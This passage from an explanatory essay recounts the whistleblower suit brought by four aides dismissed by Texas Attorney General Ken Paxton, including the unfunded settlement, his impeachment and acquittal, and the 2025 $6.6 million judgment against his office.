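Four of the five dismissed aides, Maxwell, Penley, Vassar and Blake Brickman, sued in November 2020 under the Texas Whistleblower Act, which protects public employees who report a violation of law to the authorities. Paxton's lawyers argued that the Act didn't cover reports about an elected official, but an appeals court rejected this in 2021. In February 2023 the two sides agreed to settle for $3.3 million. The state legislature had to approve the money, and legislators wanted to know why taxpayers should pay. A Texas House committee investigated the original allegations, and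 in May the House impeached Paxton by 121 votes to 23. The Senate acquitted him in September, and he returned to office. Federal prosecutors decided not to charge him.

So the strongest official response came from a dispute about the aides' dismissals, more than two years after they went to the FBI. A single dismissed aide could have started the same events by suing and settling, but would have had to pay for the lawsuit alone and might have accepted a smaller settlement that nobody in the legislature noticed.

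The settlement was never funded, so the lawsuit continued. In January 2024 Paxton's office said it would no longer contest the facts, which spared him from testifying. In April 2025 Judge Catherine Mauzy awarded the four $6.6 million, twice the amount of the settlement. That is an average of $1.65 million each, including legal costs, about four and a half years after they lost their jobs. Because the office had stopped contesting the facts, the award is weak evidence on whether Paxton took bribes. The award was against his office rather than him personally, so the state was responsible for paying it. The four aides who hadn't sued received nothing from it.
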